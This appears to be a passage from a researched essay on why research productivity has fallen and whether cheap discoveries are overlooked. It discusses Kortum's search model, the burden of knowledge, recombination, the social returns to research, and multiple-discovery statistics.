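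Earnings serve as a proxy for research ability, which nobody observes directly. People who leave research for other graduate jobs earn less than researchers who stay, which suggests that those on the edge of the profession are less able than average. The spread of researchers' earnings also widened as the profession grew.

Dividing research spending by wages is supposed to correct for a decline in researchers' average ability, but Bloom and colleagues divide by the average wage of college-educated men. If colleges admit weaker students, that average is lower than it would otherwise be. The lower wage inflates the number of effective researchers, so the adjustment misses much of the decline.

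The most recent abstract of *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* puts the fall in research productivity at half the usual estimate after accounting for differences in researchers' ability. On that basis, the eightfold fall between the 1960s and the 2000s would shrink to about fourfold. The average ability of researchers should also stop falling when research's share of the workforce stops rising, so a model that allows for this effect predicts long-run growth 1.85 times as high as one that doesn't. Adding copies of an AI system would not lower average ability, since each copy is as able as the last.

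In an appendix dated July 2026, Ekerdt and Wu add evidence that does not rely on earnings. They compared two groups of young Americans from government surveys, one followed from 1979 and the other from 1997. Those who became scientists or engineers had lower aptitude scores in the later group, while other workers' scores showed no such change. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s also drew about 40% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, for patents granted in the same year and area of technology. Ekerdt and Wu note other possible reasons for the citation result, including that later inventors may have had less experience, or that experience may help less than it used to because there is more to learn.

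Research money may also have gone to the wrong firms. Lehr (2025), in *Did R&D Misallocation Contribute to Slower Growth?*, compared the value of listed American firms' patents with their research spending from 1975 to 2014. Returns differed widely across firms, whereas they would even out if money flowed to wherever it was most productive. 78% of the variation remained when comparing firms in the same narrow industry and year. The gaps lasted for years, which makes chance or faulty measurement a less likely explanation.

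Lehr estimates that this misallocation made productivity growth 18% slower than it could have been. It also worsened over time, enough to explain a quarter of the slowdown between 1975–90 and 2000–14. Its cause is unclear. The gaps have no consistent relation to measures of financial constraints, and the best predictor is the number of inventors a firm employs, perhaps because large employers can hold down inventors' pay. Lehr accepts that ideas are getting harder to find and treats misallocation as an additional problem. Removing the misallocation completely would raise growth by about a fifth, a valuable gain, but small compared with an eightfold fall in research productivity. These estimates also take each firm's research abilities as given, so they do not measure how many good ideas are overlooked by all firms.

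A third possibility is that good ideas still appear but have less effect on the economy. Ryan Decker and colleagues, cited in an essay in the magazine Asterisk, found that the average American firm's productivity was growing as fast as before, but that less productive firms had gained market share. Suppose a firm with a productivity of 150 has 60% of a market and a firm with a productivity of 100 has the rest, for an average of 130. If new ideas raise both firms' productivity by 4% but the better firm's share drops to half, the average is still 130.

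Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates, whose work the essay also describes, attribute almost all of this loss of competitive energy to lagging firms catching up with the leaders less often. Asterisk offers several possible reasons, including market power, regulation and poorer judgement by investors, but finds no clear answer.

This could help explain why American growth in GDP per person fell from about 2.5% a year between 1948 and 1973 to about 1.4% since 2000, by Ritter's figures. It might also explain some of the crop results, since better seeds don't raise yields if farmers don't plant them. It explains chips and drugs much less well, because transistor density and drug approvals don't depend on which firm wins the most customers. For the economy as a whole, slower growth accounts for only a small part of the fall in research productivity. If ideas had stayed as easy to find, a 23-fold increase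 in effort should have made growth 10 to 23 times faster, depending on how much research was duplicated. Worsening markets would have had to cancel out nearly all of that increase.

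## Why would discovery get harder as knowledge grows?

The critics' explanations probably account for only part of the fall in research productivity, so discovery itself has presumably become harder too. In a column for VoxEU, Bloom and his co-authors compare research to drilling for oil, where newer sources cost more to extract, but they admit that it is less clear why this happens to ideas. Economists have mainly looked at two reasons: new ideas become less likely to beat what already exists, and researchers have more to learn before they can try. But every discovery also gives later researchers something new to build on, which works against both effects.

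### Searching for a record

In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, Kortum (1997) set out to explain why American research employment had grown sixfold in four decades while patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly flat. In the model, researchers draw ideas at random from a pool that never changes. Each idea is a way of making some product, and it counts as a discovery only if it beats every earlier idea for that product.

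Suppose researchers have drawn n ideas for a battery. Each of them is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the latest one is a record is 1/n. That is 50% for the second idea, 1% for the hundredth and 0.1% for the thousandth. The expected number of records after n draws is the sum of these chances:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58

A thousand draws give about 7.5 records and a million give about 14.4, so the last 999,000 draws add fewer records than the first thousand. This holds however good or bad the ideas in the pool are, and even if nobody picks the easy ideas first. Modest improvements remain just as common in the pool, but they are useless once somebody has found something better.

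The size of each record does depend on the pool. In *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), an earlier version of the paper, Kortum proved that records bring the same average percentage gain at every level of technology only if quality follows a Pareto distribution. Under this distribution, the chance that an idea beats quality q is q^(−β), which gives a long tail of rare but excellent ideas.

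If β is 3 and the best battery so far has a quality of 10, one idea in 1,000 beats it, by 50% on average. Once the best battery reaches 20, only one idea in 8,000 beats it, still by 50% on average, so the same percentage gain takes eight times as many ideas. To keep quality growing by 2% a year, the number of ideas tried must grow by 6% a year, doubling about every 12 years.

The eightfold increase also appeared in the earlier example of the idea production function, because the two models are the same. After K draws, the best quality A is roughly K^(1/β), so K is roughly A^β. If S researchers each draw one idea a year, K grows at a rate of S/K and A grows at 1/β times that rate:

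growth rate of A = (1/β) × A^(−β) × S

This is the idea production function with λ equal to 1, so in this model β measures how quickly ideas become rarer as their quality rises.

Ideas that improve on the best existing technology may become rarer faster than a Pareto distribution allows. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on models of innovation, gives an example in which the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution centred on zero. When the best technology is at 0, one idea in two improves on it. At 1, one in six does, and at 5, fewer than one in three million.

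The exponential distribution lies between these cases. Charles Jones's *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2021) shows that, under this distribution, the best idea improves with the logarithm of the number of draws. If a tenfold increase in draws improves the best idea by one unit, the next unit takes another tenfold increase. Exponentially growing research would therefore raise technology by the same absolute amount each year. That would explain how American TFP could rise in a nearly straight line, as Callum Jones and colleagues found, while research effort rose 23-fold.

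Patents once seemed to support the Pareto version. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, as expected if more draws offset worse odds. But in 2019 they received 186,000, and patenting had already grown in 121 of 129 technology classes between 1950 and 1990. Charles Jones calculates that under Kortum's assumptions, the rise in all American patents, including those of foreign inventors, would imply eight times faster economic growth. Each patent may now represent a smaller step, as it would with a thinner tail, or legal changes may have altered what counts as a patent.

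Kortum also assumed that researchers cannot choose which product to draw ideas for. In the 1994 version, he mentions that they might prefer products where there has been little progress, but leaves this out to keep the model simple. The model's fit with national trends is therefore not evidence that researchers spread their attention well.

### The burden of knowledge

In Kortum's model, researchers can start drawing ideas at once, but real researchers have to study first. Benjamin Jones argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009) that each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. Researchers can respond by studying for longer, which shortens their careers, or by specialising more narrowly, which makes them depend on teams.

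Benjamin Jones found all these responses in data on inventors and scientists. Inventors were older at their first invention, more likely to share a patent and less likely to switch fields. Nobel laureates were older when they did their prize-winning work. *Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2010) adds that great innovators do not make up for a late start by being more productive after early middle age.

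Late starts cannot explain much of the decline in research productivity. If a researcher is productive from 25 to 55, starting at 30 instead shortens the career by a sixth, which is small compared with an eightfold fall since the 1960s. Most of the burden would have to come from specialisation, through losses that are much harder to measure, such as time spent coordinating a team or ideas missed because no one person has all the relevant knowledge.

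Team size is easier to measure, but it can grow for other reasons, such as cheaper communication, costlier equipment or looser rules about who counts as an author. Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013), in *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, separated the effect of accumulated knowledge from these other causes by studying how mathematics changed when the Soviet Union collapsed. Soviet mathematicians had worked in near isolation and were far ahead in some subfields, such as partial differential equations, but not in others. After 1990, mathematicians elsewhere suddenly had much more to learn in the subfields where Soviet work had been strong.

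In those subfields, excluding papers with Soviet authors, the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.34 in the two decades before 1990 to 1.78 in the two decades after. In the other subfields it rose from 1.26 to 1.55. After adjusting for other differences, Agrawal and colleagues estimate the extra increase at about 8%. Researchers in the affected subfields also specialised more and cited more Soviet work. The same pattern appeared in Japanese journals even though few Soviet mathematicians moved to Japan, so competition from immigrants is an unlikely cause.

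This is good evidence that new knowledge leads people to work in teams. But teams also grew by almost a quarter in the subfields with little Soviet work, so the sudden inflow explains only part of the trend. The experiment did not test whether mathematicians made fewer discoveries per person.

More recent evidence on whether researchers are becoming more specialised is mixed. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?*, sampled 47,959 papers from six fields. Between 2010 and 2022, the average team grew by 37% and papers covered slightly narrower topics, but the range of topics an established researcher worked on barely changed. They found no systematic break after generative AI spread. Over a longer period, individual researchers do seem to have narrowed their range. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) cites work by Risha and colleagues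 on 2.3 million scientists, which found that the share of generalists fell from 55% to 40% between 1960 and 2020.

*Against the burden of knowledge*, a sequel to the forum post that compared the economy to a car, objects that new theories can make old learning unnecessary. Medieval astronomers spent a lifetime mastering Ptolemy's system, but after Copernicus their successors could skip it. Tools can also reduce what people need to learn. A programmer, for example, does not need to know how to make a chip. The post also argues that researchers might be older and their careers narrower because institutions are decaying and grant committees favour established people.

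The point about tools is the strongest of these. Complete replacements like Copernicus's seem rare, and a commenter on the post notes that physics students still learn Newton before Einstein. Whoever overturns a theory usually has to know it well. Institutional decay may explain some of the ageing, but it doesn't explain why teams grew faster specifically in the parts of mathematics where Soviet work arrived.

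### When combinations outrun depletion

New knowledge also gives researchers more ideas to combine. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, models research as crossing old ideas to make new ones, much as plant breeders cross varieties. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives an example that starts with 100 ideas, which make 4,950 pairs. If 1% of the pairs are useful, researchers who test them all gain 49 ideas. The resulting 149 ideas make 6,076 new pairs, which yield another 61 ideas. Progress looks gradual for a few rounds and then explodes, with the number of untested pairs rising from 1.6 million in round five to 153 million in round six.

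At that point testing becomes the limit. If each test cost $1 million, the entire American economy of 2020 could pay for only 21 million tests a year. Weitzman concludes that there will always be more than enough possible ideas, so growth ultimately depends on the capacity to turn them into usable ones. The example assumes that the share of useful pairs stays at 1% forever. If the share falls as ideas become more complicated, growth can slow or even stop.

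Charles Jones combines this with Kortum's search model by treating ideas as recipes. With N ingredients, each either included or left out, there are 2^N possible recipes, so each new ingredient doubles the number. Whether that offsets depletion depends on how quickly good recipes become scarce.

| Distribution of quality | Number of draws grows by a steady percentage | Number of ingredients grows by a steady percentage, with every recipe evaluated |
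|---|---|---|
| Pareto | Steady percentage growth | Explosive growth |
| Exponential | Equal absolute gains each year | Steady percentage growth |
| Normal | Shrinking absolute gains | Steady percentage growth, at half the rate |
| Gompertz, with an even thinner tail | Shrinking absolute gains | Equal absolute gains each year |

Recombination clearly outweighs depletion only with a Pareto distribution. With an exponential or normal distribution, the two balance, which would explain a century of fairly steady growth.

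In the right-hand column, researchers must evaluate a vast number of recipes, since 266 ingredients already allow about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe. Charles Jones replies that people can discard most bad combinations almost at once, as chess grandmasters do with bad moves. This may be true of obviously bad combinations such as chicken ice cream, but it is much less true of drugs, where bad candidates often look promising until they are tested in patients. If each evaluation takes real resources, researchers cannot keep pace with the number of recipes, and progress slows.

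Recombination should therefore help most while a field is young and researchers can still test most of the promising combinations. That could explain why cancer research became more productive early on.

### New instruments

A new instrument can make discovery easier by changing the pool of ideas that researchers draw from. A microscope makes new observations possible, and the first ones take little work. The pool in Kortum's model never changes, though he suggests in the 1994 paper that a later model could let successful research improve it.

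AcademicJobs reports that Alexander Krauss examined more than 750 major discoveries, including every Nobel Prize-winning one, and concluded that new tools and methods were the main driver. Because the sample contains only successes, it cannot show how often a new instrument leads to nothing. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (2024), an analysis of citation networks covering 213 million publications, found turning points in the growth of knowledge that often coincided with breakthroughs, new paradigms or new fields. This fits the idea that new pools of discoveries open up, although the analysis measured the growth of knowledge and not the effort behind it.

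AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is a recent example. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites a study by Hill and Stein, which found that basic research increased on proteins whose structures were previously unavailable, relative to proteins with known structures. But a better instrument does not always lower the cost of the final result. Cheaper DNA sequencing did not stop the cost of developing new drugs from rising, a trend known as Eroom's law, because sequencing was not the step that limited drug development.

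### What an AI that has read everything would change

The burden of knowledge would shrink the most. A person needs decades to learn one specialty, whereas every copy of a trained AI system starts with the same knowledge and can draw on several fields without assembling a team. If part of β comes from people needing more and more training, β should be lower for AI researchers, which would be a lasting gain. Nobody has measured how large that part is.

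In a model from *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026), researchers must keep absorbing what others have found, and progress grows only with the square root of their number (λ = 1/2). Ten times as many researchers would therefore advance about 3.2 times as fast. AI systems read much faster than people, but a large community of them would also produce far more to read, so keeping up would still take some effort.

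Reading more does much less to improve the odds of a record. The nth random draw has a 1/n chance of beating all earlier ones, whether a person or a machine makes it. An AI could avoid repeating published failures, make more draws and guess better which ones are worth testing. In mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, this could save most of the work. A promising drug still has to go through a trial, and the literature leaves out many of the failures that would help an AI guess better.

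Recombination falls in between, because an AI that has read both the stomach papers and the inner-ear papers could suggest the heartburn tablet for hearing loss, but it could not search every combination. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* reports an argument by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl that any field eventually has too many components for even a superintelligent system to search them all efficiently. Firms might also make limited use of the ability. In a theoretical model, Bazzichi and colleagues find that under some conditions, automating more research first leads firms to try more distant combinations but later pushes them back towards small, safe steps. This happens because rivals replace each invention too quickly for a risky one to be profitable.

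Some discoveries also require new measurements, which an AI can't get by reading the literature. Krauss has drawn up a table of scientific methods that is meant to reveal untried combinations of tools, and an AI could probably extend such a table and help design the instruments. Someone would still have to build and run an instrument before anyone could make the easy discoveries that depend on it.

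## If cheap discoveries exist, why has nobody made them?

The list of 100 discoveries included, by assumption, ten easy ones that researchers had skipped, but there is a strong argument that real fields have few such discoveries. Millions of trained people compete for publications, patents, prizes and profits, and an easy discovery of great value would bring its finder several of these, so somebody should have made it already. If an idea looks easy and valuable and nobody has used it, it probably doesn't work, or it takes more work than it seems to.

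The argument is adapted from the efficient-market hypothesis in finance, which holds that share prices already reflect what investors know. If a share were clearly too cheap, investors would buy it until the price rose. Even if most investors missed the bargain, a few with enough money could correct the price. Likewise, only one firm needs to bring out a better product. On this view, a cheap discovery stays unmade only if everyone who could make it fails to do so.

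Researchers sometimes use up the obvious ideas quickly. In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model that beat earlier systems on the standard tests of language processing. Researchers raced to apply it to every important problem in the field, and by mid-2019 they had finished the straightforward applications. So if an obvious idea relies on tools that have existed for several years, somebody has probably tried it, while an idea that relies on a tool only a few months old is more likely to be new.

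### Fewer gaps than GiveWell expected

A similar argument applies to charity, where donors compete to do good. *Broad market efficiency*, a 2013 post by the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes a search for opportunities that nobody was funding. GiveWell's staff had expected donors to chase moving stories and leave many well-evidenced projects unfunded, but they found that major funders often already backed the most proven and cost-effective programmes.

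In 2012 they identified improving research methods as a promising area that no major foundation seemed to work on, but then found several funders interested in it. Even dangers that sounded farfetched had funding. Tens of millions of dollars were going to asteroid detection, and US spending on biodefence had risen from about $50 million in 2000 to $1.09 billion in 2010.

GiveWell concluded that it was nearly impossible to find a promising area that everyone ignored, though many areas were underfunded. It still believed that much giving went to causes far worse than the best ones. Important work can also remain undone in an area that has money and capable people. Biodefence had a budget of a billion dollars a year, yet the United States was badly prepared for Covid a decade later. Gaps should be rarer in charity than in research, because a single unusual donor can fill a funding gap, whereas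 a discovery also needs someone able to do the work.

### What the argument assumes

Competition rules out an overlooked cheap discovery only if somebody can recognise the opportunity, has the resources to act on it and would gain by doing so.

A useful discovery can go unrecognised for decades. In the early 1950s physicists invented Markov chain Monte Carlo, a way of estimating complicated probabilities by drawing long chains of random samples. A leading statistics journal published a general version in 1970, but Bayesian statisticians, who badly needed such a method, did not take it up until about 1990. Slow computers may explain part of the delay, but some engineers and computer scientists were using the method by the early 1980s.

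Something similar happened with error-correcting codes, which let a receiver repair garbled messages. Robert Gallager invented a new family of codes in 1963, but for years afterwards textbooks said that practical codes would probably never come close to the theoretical limit. In 1996 David MacKay and Radford Neal showed that a slight variation on Gallager's codes came very close.

A scientist with a better theory often has to persuade most of the field, whereas an investor who spots a mispriced share can profit while most others stay wrong. If few people in the field understand the relevant statistics, the ones who do may lose the argument. This kind of neglect should be most common between fields whose researchers don't read each other's work, and in fields whose researchers lack a skill the discovery requires.

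Other people recognise an opportunity but lack the money, equipment or authority to pursue it, like the nurse in the heartburn tablet example. Investors cannot always help. *Innovation* (Bryan and Williams, 2021), a survey of the economics of invention, describes a problem that Kenneth Arrow identified in 1962. Nobody can fully insure researchers against failure, because an insurer cannot see how hard they are trying. People may therefore pass up risky projects that would pay off on average. This should leave the most opportunities unpursued where testing an idea costs far more than having it, and few in pure mathematics, which needs little equipment.

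Arrow's other two problems concern rewards. Ideas are cheap to copy, which causes the missing markets described earlier, and later inventors can build on them without paying. Bryan and Williams cite an estimate that society gains at least twice as much from research as the firms that do it. If poor rewards are the obstacle, the most neglected discoveries should be those that nobody can own, such as new uses for drugs without patent protection, and useful work that wins few citations.

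Rewards that are too strong can also lead researchers to crowd into one topic and neglect an easier, more valuable one. A heart drug that is only slightly better than existing ones may capture nearly the whole market, and competition to make a discovery first can draw several teams to the same problem.

### Efficient, inexploitable and adequate

Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) separates three ideas that are easy to confuse when one says that somebody would already have done it.

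A market is efficient relative to a person if that person cannot predict which way its prices will move on average. It is inexploitable if people cannot profit from its pricing errors, even when they can see them. Yudkowsky imagines a town where 20,000 overoptimistic buyers bid for 10,000 houses. Sceptics may know that prices will fall, but they cannot borrow houses and sell them, as they could with shares, so the houses stay overpriced. A society is adequate at reaching a goal if it takes up the cheap ways of doing so. For example, it is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if no obvious way to do that remains unused.

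In Yudkowsky's simplified model of science, researchers quickly take up any project that offers two citations per day of work, and funders quickly fund any project that brings enough prestige for the money. Both groups compete so hard that no easy citations or prestige are left, which makes science "inexploitable". But it can still be "inadequate", because a project that would add 100 years of healthy life per dollar can go undone if it offers too few citations or too little prestige.

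GiveWell thinks altruism and pride in good work draw people to neglected problems. Yudkowsky thinks one altruist may be enough to end the neglect if only one part of the system is broken. But altruistic researchers and funders can't do it without each other, so neglect should last longest where two parts of the system are broken at once.

Yudkowsky's own example is winter depression. His wife had not responded to the standard treatment of sitting in front of a bright lamp for half an hour, so he hung more than 100 LED bulbs around their apartment. He could find no study of treatment with much more light. The bulbs seemed to work, but a single patient with no comparison group is very weak evidence. He didn't expect to become rich or famous from the idea, since he assumed researchers had little incentive to test it.

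### The risk of seeing neglect everywhere

Incentives are imperfect in every field, so anyone who wants to dismiss the experts can find a reason. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2017) describes the book *Inadequate Equilibria* as partly a "self-conscious defense of the author's own arrogance". The Bayesian Investor blog's review, *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), argues that if the average voter could easily see how to fix these problems, somebody would probably have fixed them. People who claim to have found a fix should therefore have decent evidence that their judgement is better than average.

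Yudkowsky accepts much of this. In *Living in an Inadequate World*, a chapter of the book, he warns that a sloppy reasoner will always find inadequacy, whether or not it exists.

One of the book's main examples has also been disputed. Yudkowsky judged that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money and used this to show that an outsider can sometimes know better than the experts. *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* argues that he got the example wrong and that the error undermines a significant part of his thesis, although its author does not think the bank was wrong to print more money. If the criticism is right, the bank never carried out the policy Yudkowsky wanted, so his judgement remains untested.

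Losing this example weakens the claim that a clever outsider can tell which experts are wrong, though the account of incentives could still be right. Bad incentives are a reason to look for cheap discoveries in a field, but only a successful trial, proof or experiment can show that one existed.

### Slow progress in theory

Theoretical work is a useful test because it needs little money, so cost does little to explain delays. Luke Muehlhauser, who formerly led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, argues in *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery* that long and unnecessary delays are common. He writes that philosophers began seriously discussing in 1989 how to act when unsure which moral theory is right, although the necessary ideas existed more than 150 years earlier, in Jeremy Bentham's time. A commenter gives Bell's theorem as another example, which shows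 that quantum mechanics conflicts with a class of common-sense theories about particles. The theorem requires only first-year college mathematics, but physicists took about thirty years to find it after Einstein and two colleagues raised the underlying puzzle.

Short proofs can make discoveries look easier than they were, though, because they leave out the dead ends. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt replied to Muehlhauser that almost every promising idea he had turned out to have been explored already. When he made progress, it was typically because a problem needed several tools, each fairly rare in his field. One of his papers combined a technique from statistics with two from optimisation. His experience fits the view that discoveries are overlooked mainly where few people have the right combination of knowledge.

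Muehlhauser also admits to an exception he cannot explain. Decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, has attracted much work and can earn a philosopher a reputation, yet his institute's workshop in September 2013 produced plenty of easy results. Perhaps researchers overlook things even when the rewards are good, or perhaps philosophers would have found the results less important than the institute did.

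The results were also hard to publish. The institute tried to pay an accomplished decision theorist $20,000 to write them up for philosophers, but the job proved too much work. Persuading the field may therefore have taken more effort than having the idea.

### High returns to research

Economists also estimate the social return to research, meaning the gain to everyone rather than just to whoever pays for it. These estimates are so high that they can seem to prove that worthwhile research is being neglected.

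Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, start from a simple thought experiment. Suppose the United States stopped all research for one year and then resumed exactly the same projects. It would save the 2.7% of GDP that it normally spends on research. But every later advance would arrive a year late, leaving the country about 1.8% poorer in each future year. If people value future income at a discount of 5% a year, that permanent loss is worth 36% of one year's GDP today:

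benefit per dollar = (growth rate ÷ discount rate) ÷ research share of GDP = (0.018 ÷ 0.05) ÷ 0.027 ≈ 13.3

This assumes all growth comes from formal research. The benefit falls to between $4 and $5.30 per dollar if firms must also invest in new equipment to use the ideas, and to $4.90 if the benefits take 20 years to arrive. After weighing such corrections, Jones and Summers conservatively estimate the average benefit at about $5 per dollar.

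The next dollar spent on research may return less than the average one. In the case they consider with the most duplication, λ is 0.23, so doubling research speeds progress by only 17%, but an extra dollar still returns $3.70. Their formula gives about $6.40 if there is no duplication, even with the β of about 3 that Bloom and colleagues found for the American economy.

In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) studied changes in the research budgets of five American agencies since the Second World War, selecting those that were largely unexpected and did not seem to respond to the state of the economy. When a change in non-defence funding raised the government's stock of research capital by 1%, business productivity eventually rose by about 0.2%, with the clearest effects after 8 to 15 years. They estimated average returns of 140% to 210% on non-defence research,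 but found little evidence of lasting gains from defence research. NASA accounts for most of the non-defence budget changes they used, though leaving it out gives similar, less precise estimates.

In July 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises the US Congress, estimated the effects of an extra $30 billion a year of non-defence research for ten years (Campbell, Nelson and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating the Economic Effects of Federally Funded R&D*). Over 30 years, each dollar would add $3.57 to GDP if the government borrowed the money, or $3.82 if it cut other spending to pay for it. Less than 50 cents of this would arrive in the first decade. The CBO relies heavily on Fieldhouse and Mertens, so its figures are not independent confirmation. It also has no basis for extending them to increases above $30 billion a year, an amount equal to about 0.1% of GDP according to *How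 Much Does Federal R&D Pay Off* (2026), a post on the Conversable Economist blog.

Such returns are good evidence that rich countries invest too little in research. They also show that a large gain can remain available for a long time when those who pay for the research receive only part of the benefit. Even a national government misses much of it. *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth* (De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the United States captures only about half of the worldwide gain from its public non-defence research.

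But a high return doesn't mean that cheap discoveries have been overlooked. Suppose each of the 100 discoveries on the imaginary list is worth 640 researcher-years of work. Number 61 takes 64 researcher-years, so it returns ten times the work put in, even if nobody has skipped an easier entry. The return is high because the discovery is so valuable, even though it takes a team of 64 a year to make.

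The estimates also cover only research that people did, so they leave out neglected discoveries, which nobody pursued. And they average successes with failures. If 100 projects cost $1 million each and five of them produce $100 million apiece, research returns $5 per dollar, but each success has cost $20 million once the failures are included. Nobody could have avoided paying for the failures without knowing in advance which five projects would work. Campbell and colleagues cite evidence that even expert reviewers find this hard to predict: an extra dollar for research on one disease is at least as likely to lead to drug patents for other diseases as for the intended one.

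## Do simultaneous discoveries show that little is overlooked?

High returns to research can't show how many cheap discoveries have been overlooked. Multiple discovery, in which two or more people or teams independently find the same thing, is another kind of evidence. Alexander Graham Bell filed for his telephone patent on the same day as Elisha Gray, and Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce invented the integrated circuit within months of each other. Noyce was sure someone else would soon have invented it if his company hadn't.

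If simultaneous discovery is typical, several people are usually close to making any given discovery. When one of them misses it, another should soon make it, so few cheap discoveries would stay unmade for long.

### Lists of famous coincidences

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Robert Merton, another sociologist, had found about 260 of these "multiples" by 1961, according to the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025). Merton suspected that all discoveries are in principle multiples (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). On this view, many discoveries have only one known discoverer because others working on the same thing stopped when they heard it had been found.

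In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the law professor Mark Lemley (2011) concludes that two or more teams invent almost every significant technology at about the same time. He relies on these lists and on case histories of famous inventions such as the steamboat, which eight people have some claim to inventing.

The lists can't support the words "almost every", because Ogburn and Thomas collected 148 multiples but did not count the discoveries that one person made alone. Their list therefore can't show how common multiples are. It was also incomplete. Next Big Idea Club's *Multiple Inventions You Never Knew Existed* notes that Ogburn and Thomas thought they could extend it considerably. Lemley's case histories have a different bias, because they cover inventions that schoolchildren have heard of, and an obviously important problem is likely to attract many inventors.

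The count also depends on what qualifies as the same invention. IPBiz's *Do simultanous inventors benefit society equally?* (2016) objects that Lemley's simultaneous inventors did not have the same invention. The Wright brothers are a fairly good example. They used designs that others had already published, but a historian whom Lemley cites credits them alone with the method of twisting the wings to control the aircraft.

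Some multiple discoveries are evidence of neglect. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) includes cases in which a scientist unknowingly repeats a discovery that someone else made years before. The first discovery was available all along, but the later scientist's field had overlooked it.

Lemley also describes how Chester Carlson invented the electrostatic photocopier decades before anyone else developed a similar technology, although some of the physics came from old experiments. Large companies were working on photographic chemistry instead. If Carlson had given up, the photocopier might not have been invented for a long time.

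### Blindfolded apple pickers

In 1963, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed a statistical model that can estimate how many discoveries people miss, based on blindfolded people picking apples. If 1,000 people each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random, then on average 368 apples have no hand on them, 368 have one, 184 have two, 61 have three and 19 have four or more.

These numbers follow the Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent chance events coincide. If each available discovery has an average of μ finders, the share with exactly k finders is:

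e^(−μ) × μ^k ÷ k!

The share that nobody finds is therefore e^(−μ). With as many pickers as apples, μ is 1 and the share is 37%. In real research, μ has to be estimated from data, for example from the share of completed discoveries that are multiples, shown in the last column.

| Average finders (μ) | No finder | One finder | Two or more | Multiples as a share of discoveries made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
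| 0.06 | 94% | 6% | 0.2% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 16% | 2% | 10% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% | 69% |
| 3.6 | 3% | 10% | 87% | 90% |

If 90% of discoveries were multiples, as Lemley's conclusion suggests, researchers would miss only about 3% of what they could find. But if 10% were multiples, they would miss about 82%, so multiples can be quite common even when researchers overlook most of what they could find.

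The historical lists leave out discoveries with a single finder, but μ can still be estimated from them because the model predicts μ/3 triple discoveries for every double one. In *Select Publication Abstracts*, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton reports that the Poisson distribution accounts for almost all the variation in the lists of Merton and of Ogburn and Thomas. The fits imply that more than a third of potential discoveries have no finder, so μ is around 1. In a later study of 579 multiple discoveries, Simonton found that chance explained the pattern better than either individual genius or the idea that discoveries become inevitable at a certain time.

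However, a good fit does not establish how many discoveries people missed. Simonton ran six simulations of the same chance process under different assumptions, for example about whether researchers heard of one another's successes and failures. All six produced the same distribution of multiples but different numbers of discoveries that nobody made. Simonton also suspects that the lists omit many multiples, especially those with few contributors. If double discoveries are missing more often than triple ones, the true μ is lower than the fits imply, and researchers overlook more.

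### When attention is uneven

The apple pickers are equally likely to reach for any apple, but researchers crowd into some topics and avoid others. Suppose a field has 1,000 equally easy discoveries to make, 100 on fashionable topics, where μ is 2, and 900 on unfashionable ones, where μ is 0.05. Researchers will make about 86 of the fashionable discoveries and 44 of the unfashionable ones, and miss 87% of the total.

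About 60 of the researchers' 130 discoveries will be multiples, all but one of them on fashionable topics. A historian who collected the 60 multiples would find that a Poisson distribution with μ close to 2 fitted them well, and would conclude that researchers had missed only about 14% of the available discoveries. But multiples come mostly from crowded topics, so they provide very little evidence about topics that few people work on.

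Simonton's data provide a weak test of whether attention is uneven. If some topics are much more crowded than others, the number of finders per discovery should vary more than a simple Poisson distribution predicts. Simonton found only slightly more variation. This doesn't rule out large differences in attention across science as a whole, since the unfashionable topics in the example would hardly appear on a list of multiples.

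In the same example, doubling the research effort without redistributing it would raise the number of discoveries from 130 to about 184. Spreading the original effort evenly would raise it to about 217. This comparison assumes all discoveries are equally valuable, and researchers may have good reasons to prefer the fashionable ones.

### How often researchers are beaten to a result

More recent studies count multiples as a share of all the work in a field. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several. The best data come from structural biology, where researchers work out the shapes of proteins and submit their results to a shared database. Submissions usually stay confidential until publication, so the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein could identify teams that had worked independently on the same or closely related proteins.

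Hill and Stein found that 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017 had more than one independent discovery. In the simple Poisson model, μ would be about 0.06, and researchers would have left about 94% of the available structures unsolved while a second discovery still counted as independent. But attention in structural biology is very uneven. The most popular group of related proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

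A protein's popularity among researchers partly reflects its scientific value. Hill and Stein used information available before anyone began work on a protein, such as whether it occurs in humans, to predict how many citations its structure would earn. Proteins with higher predicted citations attracted many more teams. Papers on proteins with multiple discoveries received 26 citations over five years, against 17 for the rest. Because researchers compete for the structures that look most important, they are unlikely to overlook one that is obviously valuable and takes little work to solve. But citations measure usefulness to other scientists, so a protein that matters mainly to patients could receive few.

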